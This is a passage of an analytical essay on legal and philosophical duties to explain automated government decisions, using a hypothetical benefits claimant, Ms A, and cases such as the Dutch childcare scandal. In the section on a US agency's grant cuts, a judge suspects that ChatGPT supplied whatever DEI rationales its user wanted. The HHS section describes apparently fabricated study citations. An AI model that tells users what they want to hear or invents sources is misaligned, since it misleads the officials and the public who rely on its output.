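The amendment doesn't change Article 86, so formally the right to an explanation has applied since August 2026. But the rule that classifies the uses in Annex III as high-risk is in Section 1 of Chapter III, which doesn't apply until December 2027. An office could argue that until then it has no "high-risk" system to explain. Ms A could reply that Article 86 refers directly to Annex III, which already exists. The office's argument is probably stronger, because the postponed section gives the term "high-risk" its legal effect.

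Even if Ms A is right, the duties that would help her don't apply until December 2027. Section 2 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that deployers can interpret the output, and Section 3 requires deployers to tell people that they are subject to such a system. Until then, the office might owe her an explanation, but its supplier doesn't have to help produce it, and the AI Act doesn't require the office to tell her about the software.

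The exception for older systems could delay the duty further. If a system is already in use when the high-risk rules begin to apply, the act covers its operators only once its design changes significantly, although those serving public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The European Parliament and Council clarified that the date for the first unit of a given type and model also applies to later units. A supplier that installs its software in one benefits office in 2027 could therefore sell the same design to other offices in 2029, and they would have until August 2030 to comply.

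### France, Canada and the United Kingdom

French law requires more detail than the EU rules. If an authority bases an individual decision even partly on an algorithm, it has to say so in the decision. On request, it has to tell the person how and how much the algorithm contributed, which data it processed and where they came from, which parameters it applied to her case, with any weights, and which operations it carried out. For the fraud score, Ms A could expect to receive the relevant figures from the score table.

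In June 2018, France's Constitutional Council conditionally upheld a law that allowed authorities to make more individual decisions by algorithm alone. The authority must control the algorithm and its development well enough to explain to the person affected, in detail and in an intelligible form, how it worked in their case. The Council concluded that authorities may not make decisions solely with algorithms that revise their own rules without the authority's control and validation.

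That prohibition covers a model that keeps learning while in use. It doesn't obviously cover a large neural network that a supplier trained once and then left unchanged. But the office would still have to explain in detail how the network had treated Ms A, which it may be unable to do if the network is opaque. The French condition therefore probably excludes some fixed models too, depending on how much detail a court would demand.

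French law protects certain information from disclosure, including information that could hamper the detection of offences. The Council also ruled that if an authority can't disclose how an algorithm works without revealing such information, it may not base an individual decision on that algorithm alone. A fraud office could keep its model confidential, but a person would then have to take part in the decision.

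Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board issued in 2019, requires federal departments to rate a system's likely impact on a scale from I to IV, and their duties depend on the level. In the original version, general information on a website could be enough at level I. At level II, people could ask for an explanation when the department refused them a benefit or service. At levels III and IV, the department had to send an explanation with every refusal.

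A 2023 revision to Canada's directive set out what an explanation must contain. The explanation must describe, in general terms, the system's role, the data, the criteria and operations applied to the data, and the output. It must also justify the decision, including the principal factors that led to it. This is the clearest requirement for a factor explanation in any of these rules, and it also applies to systems that only assist an official. However, the directive is a government policy rather than a statute, so a department that ignores it mainly faces consequences within the administration.

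The United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since loosened it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lifts the general restriction on solely automated decisions, as long as the controller provides safeguards. The person must be told about the decision and be able to comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as a claimant's medical history. A decision counts as solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved in it, so it still counts if a caseworker signs whatever the model produces.

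The UK act doesn't specify whether the information about a decision has to include the factors behind it. People can still ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the Court of Justice's reading of those words in the Austrian case would help Ms A. UK courts may take that judgment into account, but they don't have to follow it because it came after the UK left the EU.

### Checking a secret calculation in the United States

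The United States has no general federal right to an explanation of automated decisions. People have instead relied on the constitutional guarantee of due process, which requires fair procedures before the government takes someone's life, liberty or property. Two cases about secret software ended differently.

In Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District (2017), teachers challenged the use of scores that a private company, SAS, had calculated from their pupils' test results. The district could end teachers' contracts based on these scores. SAS treated its method as a trade secret, and the teachers' expert said nobody could check a score without the company's equations, source code and assumptions. The district also didn't promptly correct mistakes, because recalculating one teacher's score could change everyone else's.

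A federal judge found that the teachers had no meaningful way to check that their scores were correct, and allowed their claim of unfair procedure to go to trial. The judge rejected their separate claim that the method was irrational. The judge also found that due process didn't entitle the teachers to the company's secrets, but that if a secret algorithm made fair procedure impossible, the remedy was to overturn the district's policy. The parties settled before the court reached a final judgment on the procedural claim, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores they couldn't verify.

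A Wisconsin court considered a score from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending, before sending Eric Loomis to prison. The company that makes it wouldn't disclose how it weighted the factors. In State v. Loomis (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence, partly because Loomis could check the answers and records that went into the score. But it barred judges from treating the score as the deciding factor, and it required future presentence reports that include a score to warn about the program's limits, including its secrecy.

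If checking the inputs is enough, the office only has to show Ms A the income change and the address mismatch, so that she can correct the typing error. If she must also be able to check the calculation, she needs something like the score table. The two rulings don't strictly contradict each other, because the Houston scores could decide whether a teacher kept a job, while the COMPAS score was supposed to be only one of several considerations. The Houston reasoning therefore better fits a program that selects people for review on its own.

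### When an agency asks ChatGPT for reasons

The Administrative Procedure Act gives federal agencies a further duty to explain their actions. Courts can set aside an action as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency doesn't explain it satisfactorily. Recent cases have tested whether reasons that a language model wrote, or may have written, satisfy this duty.

The largest case began in April 2025, when the government cancelled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities, worth over 100 million dollars. *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026) describes how two employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body created that year, chose which grants to cancel. They looked for links to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), which the new administration opposed. One of them, Justin Fox, pasted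 short project descriptions into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to begin its answer with yes or no and stay under 120 characters.

Fox didn't define DEI for ChatGPT and didn't know how it interpreted the term. Neither employee read the grant applications. ChatGPT classified a history of how the plastics industry had influenced building codes as DEI, with a rationale that summarized the project and ended in "#DEI". Fox copied such rationales into the spreadsheets used to choose grants for cancellation. The agency's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, didn't know ChatGPT had written the rationales, and later agreed under questioning that some made no sense.

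The grantees received a different explanation. One version of the cancellation letter, which DOGE employees sent under McDonald's name, said that their grants no longer served the agency's needs and priorities and materially failed to comply with the grant terms. The letter mentioned neither DEI nor ChatGPT. A historian of plastics could have spent weeks proving that the project had complied with every term without changing the outcome.

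The government first gave the court 27 documents as its full record of the decision. In December 2025, McMahon ruled that they contained no explanation, written at the time, of how anyone had selected the grants, and that an agency can't defend its action with reasons constructed afterwards. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents, which revealed the actual method, including the keyword searches and use of ChatGPT. To support the demand for the agency's original reasons, the judge cited a 2019 Supreme Court ruling that agencies owe "genuine justifications". In the terms of TS 6254, these would be rationales, because they have to be the grounds on which the agency really acted.

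McMahon's final ruling, which Bloomberg Law's *DOGE Slammed by Judge for AI Use in Cutting $100 Million* (2026) dates to 7 May, found that the cancellations violated free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no authority to make them. It did not rest on the duty to explain, so the case supports a right to an explanation less than its facts might suggest. Its clearest lesson about language models is that the government is responsible for how it uses them. The government argued that any discrimination was ChatGPT's doing. SDNY Blog's *The Devil Made Me Do It Defense Rejected* quotes the judge's reply: "There is no distinction to be drawn here between the Government and ChatGPT."

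The court reached this result without anyone having to examine ChatGPT's internal workings. *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) calls the exchange with the chatbot a kind of smoking gun that is extremely rare in constitutional cases, because the question and answers made the government's motive so plain. The judge suspected that ChatGPT had supplied whatever rationales the user seemed to want. That may be true, but showing it would have required a different kind of evidence, and the outcome didn't depend on it.

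The second case concerned a policy rather than individual decisions. In 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) changed the conditions for grants to prevent teenage pregnancy, citing research in support. According to Techdirt's *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* (2026), two of seven cited articles appeared to be entirely made up, and three others were not in the journals named. On 19 August, *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Cooper, 2026) temporarily blocked the policy in part. The judge considered the policy likely to be arbitrary and capricious and, as K-12 Dive reports, wrote that HHS may not impose its views in an "unreasonable or unexplained" way.

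The judge called such citations a "hallmark" of AI but didn't find that HHS had used it, although Techdirt's headline presents its use as a fact. The legal problem would be the same if an official had invented the studies, because an agency has to support its policy with evidence that exists. The ruling is provisional, and it didn't restore the grants that HHS had already ended, because the judge doubted that the court had the power to do so.

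### Factors, logic or mechanism

The duties differ most in what they require an authority to explain.

| Duty | Who owes it, and when | Factors | Role or logic | Internal mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General duty to give reasons | The authority, with the decision or on request | Facts that support the legal ground | No | No |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The controller, on request | The personal data used | Yes, as actually applied | Not step by step |
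| AI Act, Article 86 | The deployer, on request | Unclear, but probably | Yes, the system's role | No |
| French rules on algorithms | The authority, on request | Yes, with any weights | Yes | Partly, as the operations carried out |
| Canadian directive | The federal department, depending on impact | Yes, the principal ones | Yes | Only in general terms |
| UK law after the 2025 act | The controller, partly on request | Not specified | Yes | No |
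| US due process | The authority, before or after the loss | Inputs that the person can check | Possibly, if needed to check the result | No |
| US Administrative Procedure Act | The federal agency, when it acts and in court | The grounds on which it really acted | As far as the court needs the record | No |

No duty in the table clearly entitles a person to a complete account of a model's internal steps. In the Austrian case, the Court of Justice referred to a right to an explanation of "the functioning of the mechanism", where "mechanism" means the decision-making procedure. The Court also rejected a detailed description of every step as a sufficient answer.

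The signal program is a harder case because it scores Ms A partly on an internal step called "probably moved abroad". An explanation could give the principal factors, as Canada requires, and still leave that step out. The French duty to describe the operations should cover it. The GDPR might also cover it, since treating someone as a likely emigrant is arguably one of the "principles actually applied". If the office stores the label in her file, she could also request it as her personal data.

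An office that uses a large neural network may have no such label to disclose. Most of these laws don't say what happens then, but the French Constitutional Council ruled that an authority may not leave a decision to an algorithm alone if it can't explain in detail how the algorithm treated the person concerned.

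## The case for requiring explanations from governments

A parliament that creates a legal duty to explain can also repeal it, so it matters whether governments would owe people explanations even without a law. The main arguments that they would are that explanations help people contest decisions, help uncover errors, support democratic legitimacy and build public trust. These arguments support different kinds of explanation, and the argument from trust is much weaker than the others.

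### Contesting a decision

The most familiar argument is about Ms A's chances of fighting the decision.

1. People should have an effective way to contest government decisions that seriously harm them.
2. They can't contest a decision effectively without knowing its grounds.
3. Often nobody but the authority can tell them the grounds.
4. Therefore, the authority should tell them.

*Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008) describes American benefit systems that left people without clear reasons for decisions. Programs in California and Texas ended people's benefits with no advance notice. When programs did send notices, these often gave little idea of the reasons. The systems in Colorado and Texas kept no record of the facts and rules behind each step, so nobody could reconstruct the reasons later. This makes a hearing less useful, because the official in charge tends to presume that the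 computer is right, and the claimant can't show where it went wrong.

Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022) gives a more general defence, based on what it calls informed self-advocacy. This means being able to get decision-makers to consider your interests, plan your behaviour to fit the rules, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. Kafka's Josef K., whom the authorities execute without ever naming the charge, can do none of these things. Vredenburgh thinks people need these abilities in any institution that has power over them and that they can't realistically avoid. For explanation to be a right, it must also protect these abilities better than the alternatives would, without imposing too great a burden.

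Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that in most cases there is no such right. They claim that the most popular versions, including a right to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision, are superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or not the best way to secure what matters. One might say, for example, that Ms A needs a correct decision rather than an explanation, and that the office could get the decision right by having a second caseworker assess her from scratch. Karlan and Kugelberg accept that sometimes only an explanation would catch an unjustified decision, but they consider these cases too rare and scattered to support something as weighty as a right.

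They have a point about the second premise, which is false if it means that nobody can contest a decision without knowing the grounds. Vredenburgh describes the case of Kyle Behm, whom several employers rejected in 2012 and 2013 after personality tests. He learned from a friend that he had scored "red", the lowest result, but nothing more. His father, a retired lawyer, used that to file a discrimination complaint. But most applicants don't have a father who is a lawyer, and Vredenburgh doubts that they would have complained. To see what is wrong with using a test, they would need to know why the employer thought it relevant to the job.

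A second caseworker wouldn't necessarily help Ms A either, because he would find the same mismatched address in the same file and quite possibly reach the same result. Only Ms A can tell him that the address is wrong, and she won't think to do so unless someone tells her that it affected the decision. Even if decisions that only an explanation would correct are rare, nobody can identify them in advance. A right of appeal also covers everyone, including people whose decisions were right.

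Karlan and Kugelberg's objection is therefore more convincing against a right to an explanation of every automated decision than against a duty to give the grounds for seriously harmful ones. Supporters of reason-giving also accept limits. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) gives the example of a driver filmed running a red light, who needs only a simple description of what happened. It adds that some decisions matter too little to require an explanation.

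The argument supports explaining both the factors and the rule. Ms A needs the factors to correct her data, and the rule to argue that the office shouldn't hold those factors against her. Vredenburgh puts more weight on the rule, and thinks people usually don't need to know what motivated the decision in their own case. In Australia, a government program looked for overpaid benefits by spreading each person's annual income evenly over the year. If someone earned 26,000 dollars in six months and nothing in the other six, the program would assume 1,000 dollars in every fortnight, including the thirteen in which this person earned nothing and was entitled to support. Once public campaigns had explained the method, people could correct mistaken debt notices without learning anything more about their own case. But that worked because the same faulty method had produced all the notices. Publishing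 the rule wouldn't reveal a typing error in one person's file.

A counterfactual explanation gives people less basis for challenging a decision. In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk imagines a child protection system that tells parents what they must do to keep their child, such as giving up alcohol or moving house. They would have little choice but to obey, even if they couldn't see what moving had to do with the child's safety. Pamuk accepts that such advice helps people get what they want, but points out that it also increases the state's power over their private lives.

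People rarely need an explanation of a system's mechanism to contest a decision, but Citron suggests that expert testimony about a program's source code could overcome a hearing officer's faith in the computer. If a court weighed the expert's fee against one person's benefits, it would probably refuse to require the testimony, even though fixing a software fault once would help every later applicant.

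### Finding errors and unlawful grounds

Explanations might also bring faults to light that affect many people.

1. Governments should find and correct decisions that rest on wrong data or forbidden criteria.
2. Some of these faults stay hidden until the people affected see what counted against them.
3. Therefore, governments should show people what counted against them.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is a good test of the second premise. The tax authority stopped parents' childcare benefits and demanded large repayments, often over supposed fraud. Amnesty International's *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021) describes the authority's risk model, a self-learning algorithm, as a small but important part of what went wrong.

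Eychenne's *In the Netherlands, a Discriminatory Algorithm has Impoverished Thousands of Families* reports that, from 2013, the model gave each claimant a score from 0 to 1 for the supposed probability that the claim was incorrect or fraudulent. An official then had to review the claims it flagged. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. DutchNews' *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling* (2021) reports that Amnesty found applicants without it received higher risk scores.

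The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, found that the model had used applicants' nationality from at least March 2016 to October 2018. In July 2020 it concluded that this was discriminatory. Using nationality was also unnecessary because less intrusive options existed, according to a government letter in Officiële bekendmakingen. The authority later fined the finance minister 2.75 million euros for this and other unlawful processing of nationality data.

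EDRi's *Amnesty International calls to ban discriminatory algorithms in its report Xenophobic Machines* explains that parents who asked at the time what mistake they had made got no answer, partly because the officials didn't know. The system gave the reviewing official no information about why a score was high. In 2014, the authority told Leigh-Anne Jansen and her husband to prove that they had spent their benefit on childcare. They sent the details, but in Jansen's account, which Eychenne reports, the tax office kept demanding more documents without specifying which. Then the payments stopped, and the couple received demands for thousands of euros.

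An explanation would probably have exposed the fault in using citizenship as an input. If letters had listed "not a Dutch citizen" as a factor, any parent or lawyer could have challenged it years before the regulator ruled on it. To write such letters, the authority would also have had to find out what produced the scores, which its own reviewers couldn't see.

The model also used the age of a person's citizen service number, that is, how long ago the state had issued it. This probably worked as a stand-in for migration, since people born in the Netherlands normally get a number soon after birth and immigrants get one after they arrive. A parent who read "age of citizen service number" in a letter would have had little reason to suspect discrimination. The problem emerged after the government published the model at parliament's request (Eerste Kamer, 2024). An analysis sent to parliament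 covered everyone whom officials had reviewed between 2014 and 2019 because the model selected them, and it showed the discriminatory effect (Ministerie van Financiën, 2022).

An explanation of a risk score wouldn't have helped the Jansens much either, whether or not the model had selected them. They needed to know which document was missing and which rule required it. Officials could have told them that without understanding the model.

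The people who raised concerns about nationality had not received individual explanations. According to Nextens, a childminding agency in Eindhoven discovered in 2016 that the tax authority kept parents' second nationality in a spreadsheet. A nursery in Almere complained after half of its parents, almost all of them of foreign descent, lost their benefit. These complaints led to the regulator's investigation. Both organizations dealt with many parents, so they could notice a pattern that no single family could see.

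This is the main difficulty for the argument, because it suggests that governments should pay for audits instead of letters. Evidence from Denmark and Rotterdam also supports audits. Denmark's "Model Abroad", a real counterpart to the invented signal "probably moved abroad", uses nationality to look for people who have left the country but still claim benefits. Fortune's *Denmark renowned safety net turns into a political battleground* (2024) reports Amnesty's figure that 90 per cent of the cases opened because of the model were not fraud. A letter to one recipient couldn't have revealed that error rate. In Rotterdam, Lighthouse Reports obtained the city's risk model for welfare recipients and showed by experiment that it systematically cast suspicion on vulnerable groups.

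But audits and explanations catch different faults. An audit might show that 3 per cent of addresses in the benefits office's files are out of date without showing whose, whereas Ms A could recognize a wrong address at a glance. Individual letters can also prompt an audit. If the nursery's parents had each received a letter that mentioned citizenship, the nursery could have gone to the regulator with documents instead of a suspicion. The second premise therefore holds for wrong data and plainly forbidden criteria, but mostly fails for stand-ins, which look harmless in a single case.

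The argument supports a factor explanation, which must be faithful. A justification, as ISO/IEC TS 6254 uses the term, could cite another sufficient ground for a review and omit citizenship. Mechanism explanations become useful when a network learns to combine many inputs into a proxy for nationality, but they would be more useful to an auditor than to a parent.

### Owing reasons to the governed

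If a secret system never made a mistake, the arguments from contestation and error would be much weaker. Many people would still object to living under it, and the argument from legitimacy is an attempt to explain why.

1. A government has power over people who can't opt out, and exercises it in the name of all citizens.
2. Whoever holds such power owes the people subject to it reasons that they can examine and challenge.
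3. When a government uses an AI system to make decisions, it is still exercising that power.
4. Therefore, it owes people reasons for those decisions.

The philosopher Seth Lazar defends a version of the second premise. According to MINT Research's summary in *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation, in Oxford Studies in Political Philosophy*, people in general must be able to know about governing power and challenge it if necessary, and opaque computer systems could make this impossible. Reuben Binns starts from public reason, the idea that political power is acceptable only if it is justified by considerations that reasonable citizens can share. As Pamuk describes the view, governments must justify algorithmic systems by values that nobody can reasonably reject. The justification "fraud takes money from people who need it" might pass this test, but "foreigners are less honest" would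 not.

Pamuk objects that this approach leaves citizens too passive, because it judges a justification by a rational standard that is not open to political dispute. Pamuk would have officials defend their systems in public, with partisan reasons if necessary, and let citizens question them and hold them to account. This seems to describe democratic practice better, since a government can lose the argument over its fraud model in parliament or at an election even if a reasonable person could accept its reasons.

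It is less obvious why governments should have a stronger duty to explain their decisions than shops or banks. The lack of alternatives distinguishes a benefits office from a shop, but doesn't do much to distinguish it from a bank. Someone whom a shop turns away can usually go to another one, while Ms A has only one benefits office. A person who can't get a loan anywhere may be no better off than she is, and Vredenburgh extends the right to explanation to private institutions that people can't avoid. US law already requires lenders to give the principal reasons when they refuse credit.

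The better reason is that a government acts in its citizens' name. Vredenburgh holds that people have an interest in an equal opportunity to influence public decisions, but that in the private sphere they generally have only an interest in having their interests taken into account. A bank could meet its obligations by telling a customer that her debts are too high, without publicly defending its lending policy. The benefits office owes Ms A an explanation of why she is under review and, as a citizen, a defence of having a fraud model that works this way.

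Karlan and Kugelberg reject the public-reason version of the right as well. They also argue that its supporters unjustifiably demand more of certain automated decisions than of comparable policies based on social or natural science. For example, a government may set pension contributions using population forecasts that hardly anyone can follow, and few people think it owes every contributor an explanation of the forecasting model.

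One reply to this objection is that the argument doesn't depend on computers. Vredenburgh says an opaque bureaucracy raises the same complaint as an opaque algorithm, so a government that bases pensions on a forecast owes the public reasons for that too. Another is that parliament can debate a forecast that applies to everyone alike, whereas a score singles out one person. Still, the objection shows that much of what legitimacy requires is an obligation to the public as a whole, which the government can't meet by writing to people one at a time.

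This argument therefore supports explaining the rule, its legal basis and the reasons for having it. The legal text alone may not be enough, because Citron found that programmers routinely change the substance of rules when they translate them into code. The public needs to know the rule the program applies. If that rule differs from the one parliament passed, the office has no democratic authority for the difference.

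Lists of factors do less for legitimacy. In March 2025 the US State Department announced "Catch and Revoke", a policy of using an AI tool to search foreign students' social media accounts for support of terrorist groups and revoking the visas of those it flagged. Pamuk reports 1,400 revocations in the first month and a half. The students saw no evidence, and the government didn't explain how it was using the tool. If it had published the phrases the tool weighted most heavily, students would have learned what not to write, but the public would still not know why the government was using social media posts to decide who may stay, or how many mistakes it was willing to accept.

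Pamuk wants governments to focus on explaining what a system is meant to achieve, how well it does so, and how it distributes benefits and burdens across society. The benefits office would have to explain why it built software to find fraud rather than, for instance, people who claim less than they are entitled to. It would also have to defend a model that subjects people who move house often to more reviews. None of these explanations requires describing the model's internal steps.

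### Trust, raised or deserved

Governments themselves may find the last argument the most attractive.

1. Public services work better when people trust them.
2. Explanations increase trust.
3. Therefore, public authorities should explain their decisions.

Grimmelikhuijsen's *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (2023) tested the second premise in two hypothetical situations, a refused visa application and a suspicion of welfare fraud. It compared explainability with accessibility (roughly, whether outsiders can access the algorithm). Explainability had the stronger effect on trust, and part of that effect extended to trust in the human decision-maker. However, the effects were not robust across the two situations, so a result about visas may not apply to fraud reviews. Fang and colleagues repeated the study in 2025, and FORRT's entry of the same title in a database of replications classes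 the outcome as mixed. Explainability again increased trust, but this time accessibility did matter.

For *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems*, Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues (2025) built a mock version of a system that the Dutch police use to give the public recommendations. In a representative sample of 717 people, some saw an explanation of the procedure, some saw a rationale for the recommendation and some saw both. Every version increased trust and made people more likely to follow the recommendation. A second experiment, with 1,005 people, added instructions on how participants could get the outcome they wanted. *Trust in algorithmic recommendations*, an early summary of this research from 2021, describes the overall increase as "major", but says that the type of explanation made a limited difference and that the instructions had a limited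 effect.

Other results are weaker. *Explaining Algorithms* (Boulu-Reshef and Louafi, 2026) surveyed nationally representative samples of adults in France, Germany and Italy about six systems in areas such as health, employment and public services. Adding a non-technical explanation to a neutral description made people modestly more willing to let the systems decide. *Trust in algorithms* (2025), a study of 1,921 people in 20 countries, found no apparent effect of explainability on trust. It asked about algorithms in general, not only those that governments use, so it doesn't directly contradict the police experiments.

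The studies suggest that explanations often increase trust in public authorities, by an amount that depends on the setting. But they seem to do so almost regardless of what they contain, which is a problem for the argument. Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues suggest that people may be responding to the government's effort to explain. In the three-country survey, too, the explanations worked mainly by improving people's attitudes to the systems, and less by changing their beliefs. If so, a polite letter with a false reason might work as well as one with a true reason, and an authority that only wanted to be trusted would have no incentive to give the true one.

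An authority deserves trust only if its decisions are reliable and fair. To test whether explanations help people judge that, researchers would have to vary the quality of the system as well as the explanation. Suppose they truthfully described two fraud models, one sound and one that penalizes foreigners. If trust in both rose from 5 to 6 on a ten-point scale, the explanations would have increased trust without helping people distinguish the sound model from the unfair one. Useful explanations would increase trust in the sound model and reduce it in the other. In the Dutch case, an honest letter saying that the model used citizenship as an input should have made parents trust the tax authority less.

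Supporters can repair the argument about trust by claiming that explanations help people give the right amount of trust, rather than that they increase it. This is close to what Pamuk asks for. Pamuk considers it dangerous to defend transparency merely as a way to cultivate trust, unless institutions let the public assess whether an authority deserves it. But the repaired argument needs explanations that people can check and use to find faults, so it relies mostly on the arguments about contestation and error.

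The original argument gives no reason to prefer any one of factors, mechanisms or rules, because the police experiments found so little difference between types of explanation. The repaired version supports faithful explanations of the factors, along with published figures on how often the system is wrong. If Ms A learned that nine out of ten reviews find nothing, she might reasonably trust a fraud score less, however well the office explained her own.

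## The case against, and what could replace explanations

Critics of a general duty to explain doubt that an explanation is a good remedy if the office gets Ms A's case wrong, and they give several unrelated reasons. Few of them think the error doesn't matter, and some would rather spend the money on testing, audits or bans.

### Officials are opaque too

In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to prefer the pair on the far right, but nobody gave its position as a reason, and almost all denied that it could have mattered. A caseworker could likewise believe that she refused a payment because the rent was affordable, when the applicant's manner influenced her more.

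*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, by Zerilli, Knott, Maclaurin and Gavaghan (2019), draws on evidence of this kind to argue that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets the argument out in three steps:

1. Opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers.
2. If that is so, it is a mistake to worry that they should be more transparent.
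3. Therefore, the worry is a mistake.

The double standard may have a psychological cause. According to Young (2022), Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues think people object more to opaque algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide.

The argument still leaves room for some explanations. Zerilli and colleagues object to demands for a system's "architectural innards", but accept explanations at the level people use for each other. In one of their examples, a driver learns that she would have qualified for the cheapest insurance if at most 10 per cent of her driving had been at night. Ms A could ask for the same kind of explanation. Officials already owe people reasons, so equal treatment would extend that duty to offices that use software. An article on the legal blog Verfassungsblog recommends keeping the existing human standard, because the agency then stays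 fully responsible for a decision however it was produced.

It is also doubtful that the standard of explanation we accept from people is high enough for machines. Hill rejects the second step because an AI system can be opaque in a different way from a person. Other critics point out that an engineer can rerun the fraud program with a different address, which is impossible with a caseworker's decision. Engineers also choose how a program works, so they are more responsible for its design than anyone is for how a caseworker's brain works.

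Sometimes people need to know how a system was designed. When a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in 2018, killing all 189 people on board, the flight software had pushed the nose down because a reading indicated that it was too high. That explains the software's action in the everyday sense, but to prevent another crash, engineers had to know that the software relied on a single sensor, which had failed.

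Supporters of a double standard also argue that one program can repeat the same mistake in thousands of cases. Zerilli and colleagues reply that higher stakes justify more transparency from anyone, human or machine. That seems right, but by the same reasoning a program that scores every applicant in the country needs closer examination than one caseworker does. The objection to a double standard is therefore convincing against putting mechanism explanations in everyone's letters, but not against explaining the factors or letting auditors look inside the model.

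### The price in accuracy

If an opaque model makes fewer mistakes than any readable one, an office that has to use a readable model will wrong more people. The argument is most persuasive in medicine, where doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and few patients would have wanted them to wait. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* mentions the charge that preferring interpretable systems may be a "lethal prejudice", and replies that clinicians may prefer them even to more accurate black boxes. That preference matters because an accurate system does no good if doctors ignore it.

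A duty to explain doesn't necessarily require a readable model, since an office can attach an explanation tool to an opaque one. The accuracy argument applies only if the law rejects such tools. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that people should reject them for high-stakes decisions and that developers should build interpretable models instead. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) questions whether black boxes are ever necessary for such decisions, and says that most people who use machine learning don't try to build an interpretable model.

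In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues measured the difference on two public-policy tasks. One was to predict which of 1,044 Portuguese school students would fail, so that a school could offer them tutoring. The other was to predict which of about 21,600 houses in King County, in the US state of Washington, would sell for at least 645,000 dollars, so that tax assessors could inspect them. The researchers assumed that the school could tutor only a quarter of the students and the assessors could inspect only a quarter of the houses, so they also measured how often each model was right about the quarter it ranked highest.

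| Measure | Best opaque model | Best readable model |
|---|---|---|
| Students, all predictions | 89% | 88% |
| Students, top quarter | 77% | 77% |
| Houses, all predictions | 89% | 88% |
| Houses, top quarter | 85% | 78% |

The overall figures make all the models look better than they are, because a baseline that ignored the inputs scored 77 per cent on students and 75 per cent on houses. On three of the four measures, the readable models did almost as well as the opaque ones. But if assessors inspected 1,000 houses from the top quarter, using the opaque model would lead them to about 70 more of the right houses.

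Bell and colleagues then tested how well people understood the models, with 168 participants from education and 168 from the property business. Each participant saw one opaque and one readable model, and tried to predict a result and name the most important feature. On average, they did no better with the readable models, and they found them more confusing. Many of those shown a decision tree chose the top feature as the most important, contrary to the instructions.

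This is good evidence that a readable model isn't clear to everyone, but weaker evidence that an office can use the most accurate model without losing any understanding. The opaque model participants saw was a random forest, which combines many decision trees. It did no better on the top-quarter measure than the best readable model they saw. The 85 per cent for houses came from a different opaque model, XGBoost, which the researchers didn't test on people.

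A newer and much larger study, *Trading off performance and human oversight in algorithmic policy* (Nielsen, Raaschou-Pedersen and colleagues, 2024), also found a small gap. It used Danish records to predict which students would complete their degrees, and measured how often a model gave a higher score to a student who finished than to one who didn't. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Predictions based on average school grades and choice of programme gave up to 64.6 per cent. Logistic regression, a simple formula, gave 68.5 per cent with more detailed grades, and a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, gave 69.6 per cent.

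That last percentage point does make a difference. If universities had to reject the lowest-ranked tenth of their students, Nielsen and colleagues estimate that using the simple formula would bring the government 86 million US dollars more a year than using the current rankings. The transformer would add another 31 million dollars and 136 graduates, so the simple formula would provide nearly three-quarters of the financial gain. These figures cover only admitted students, and the gap might be different among all applicants.

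An opaque model might also be fairer. In *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Interpretability in Machine Learning*, Agarwal proves within a formal framework that for any simple classifier, some more complex one is both fairer and more accurate. Developers still have to find that classifier, and the improvement could be tiny.

Readable models usually seem to lose little accuracy on data in tables, though sometimes they lose enough to matter. Neither study covers free text, such as a letter from a landlord, where a short formula would probably do much worse than a language model. A sensible rule would make the office build a good readable model first and publish how much accuracy it would lose by using it. The office would then need to show a large loss to justify using an opaque model.

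### Choosing a flattering explanation

An explanation might also make a bad decision look sound. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, distinguish cooperative situations, such as developers looking for a bug, from adversarial ones, where the explainer and the person asking want different things. A bank that has refused a loan has little reason to give the customer material for a complaint. There are many plausible ways to explain an opaque model's result and no objectively correct one, so the bank can choose the explanation that suits it.

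Dishonest suppliers can build models that deceive explanation tools, but Bordt and colleagues argue that they don't need to. In a dataset on German borrowers with 20 features, they found over 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person. All of these could be true, and a lender could pick the least embarrassing. The available explanations also depend on the choice of model. In a dataset on breast tumours, a linear model had many counterfactual explanations that changed only one feature, while a similarly accurate random forest had none. In the same dataset, the SHAP explanations for a model with 96 per cent accuracy were hard to distinguish from those for a model trained on random labels, so a neat bar chart of SHAP values is not evidence that a model has learned anything.

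The law can take away much of this choice by requiring the office to list every fact in Ms A's file that, changed on its own, would have spared her the review. With 20 features, the list can't have more than 20 entries, and an auditor can check each by rerunning the program. If the list is empty, the office should have to say so and look for pairs of facts. The office would still choose the model, but it couldn't pick one convenient answer out of many.

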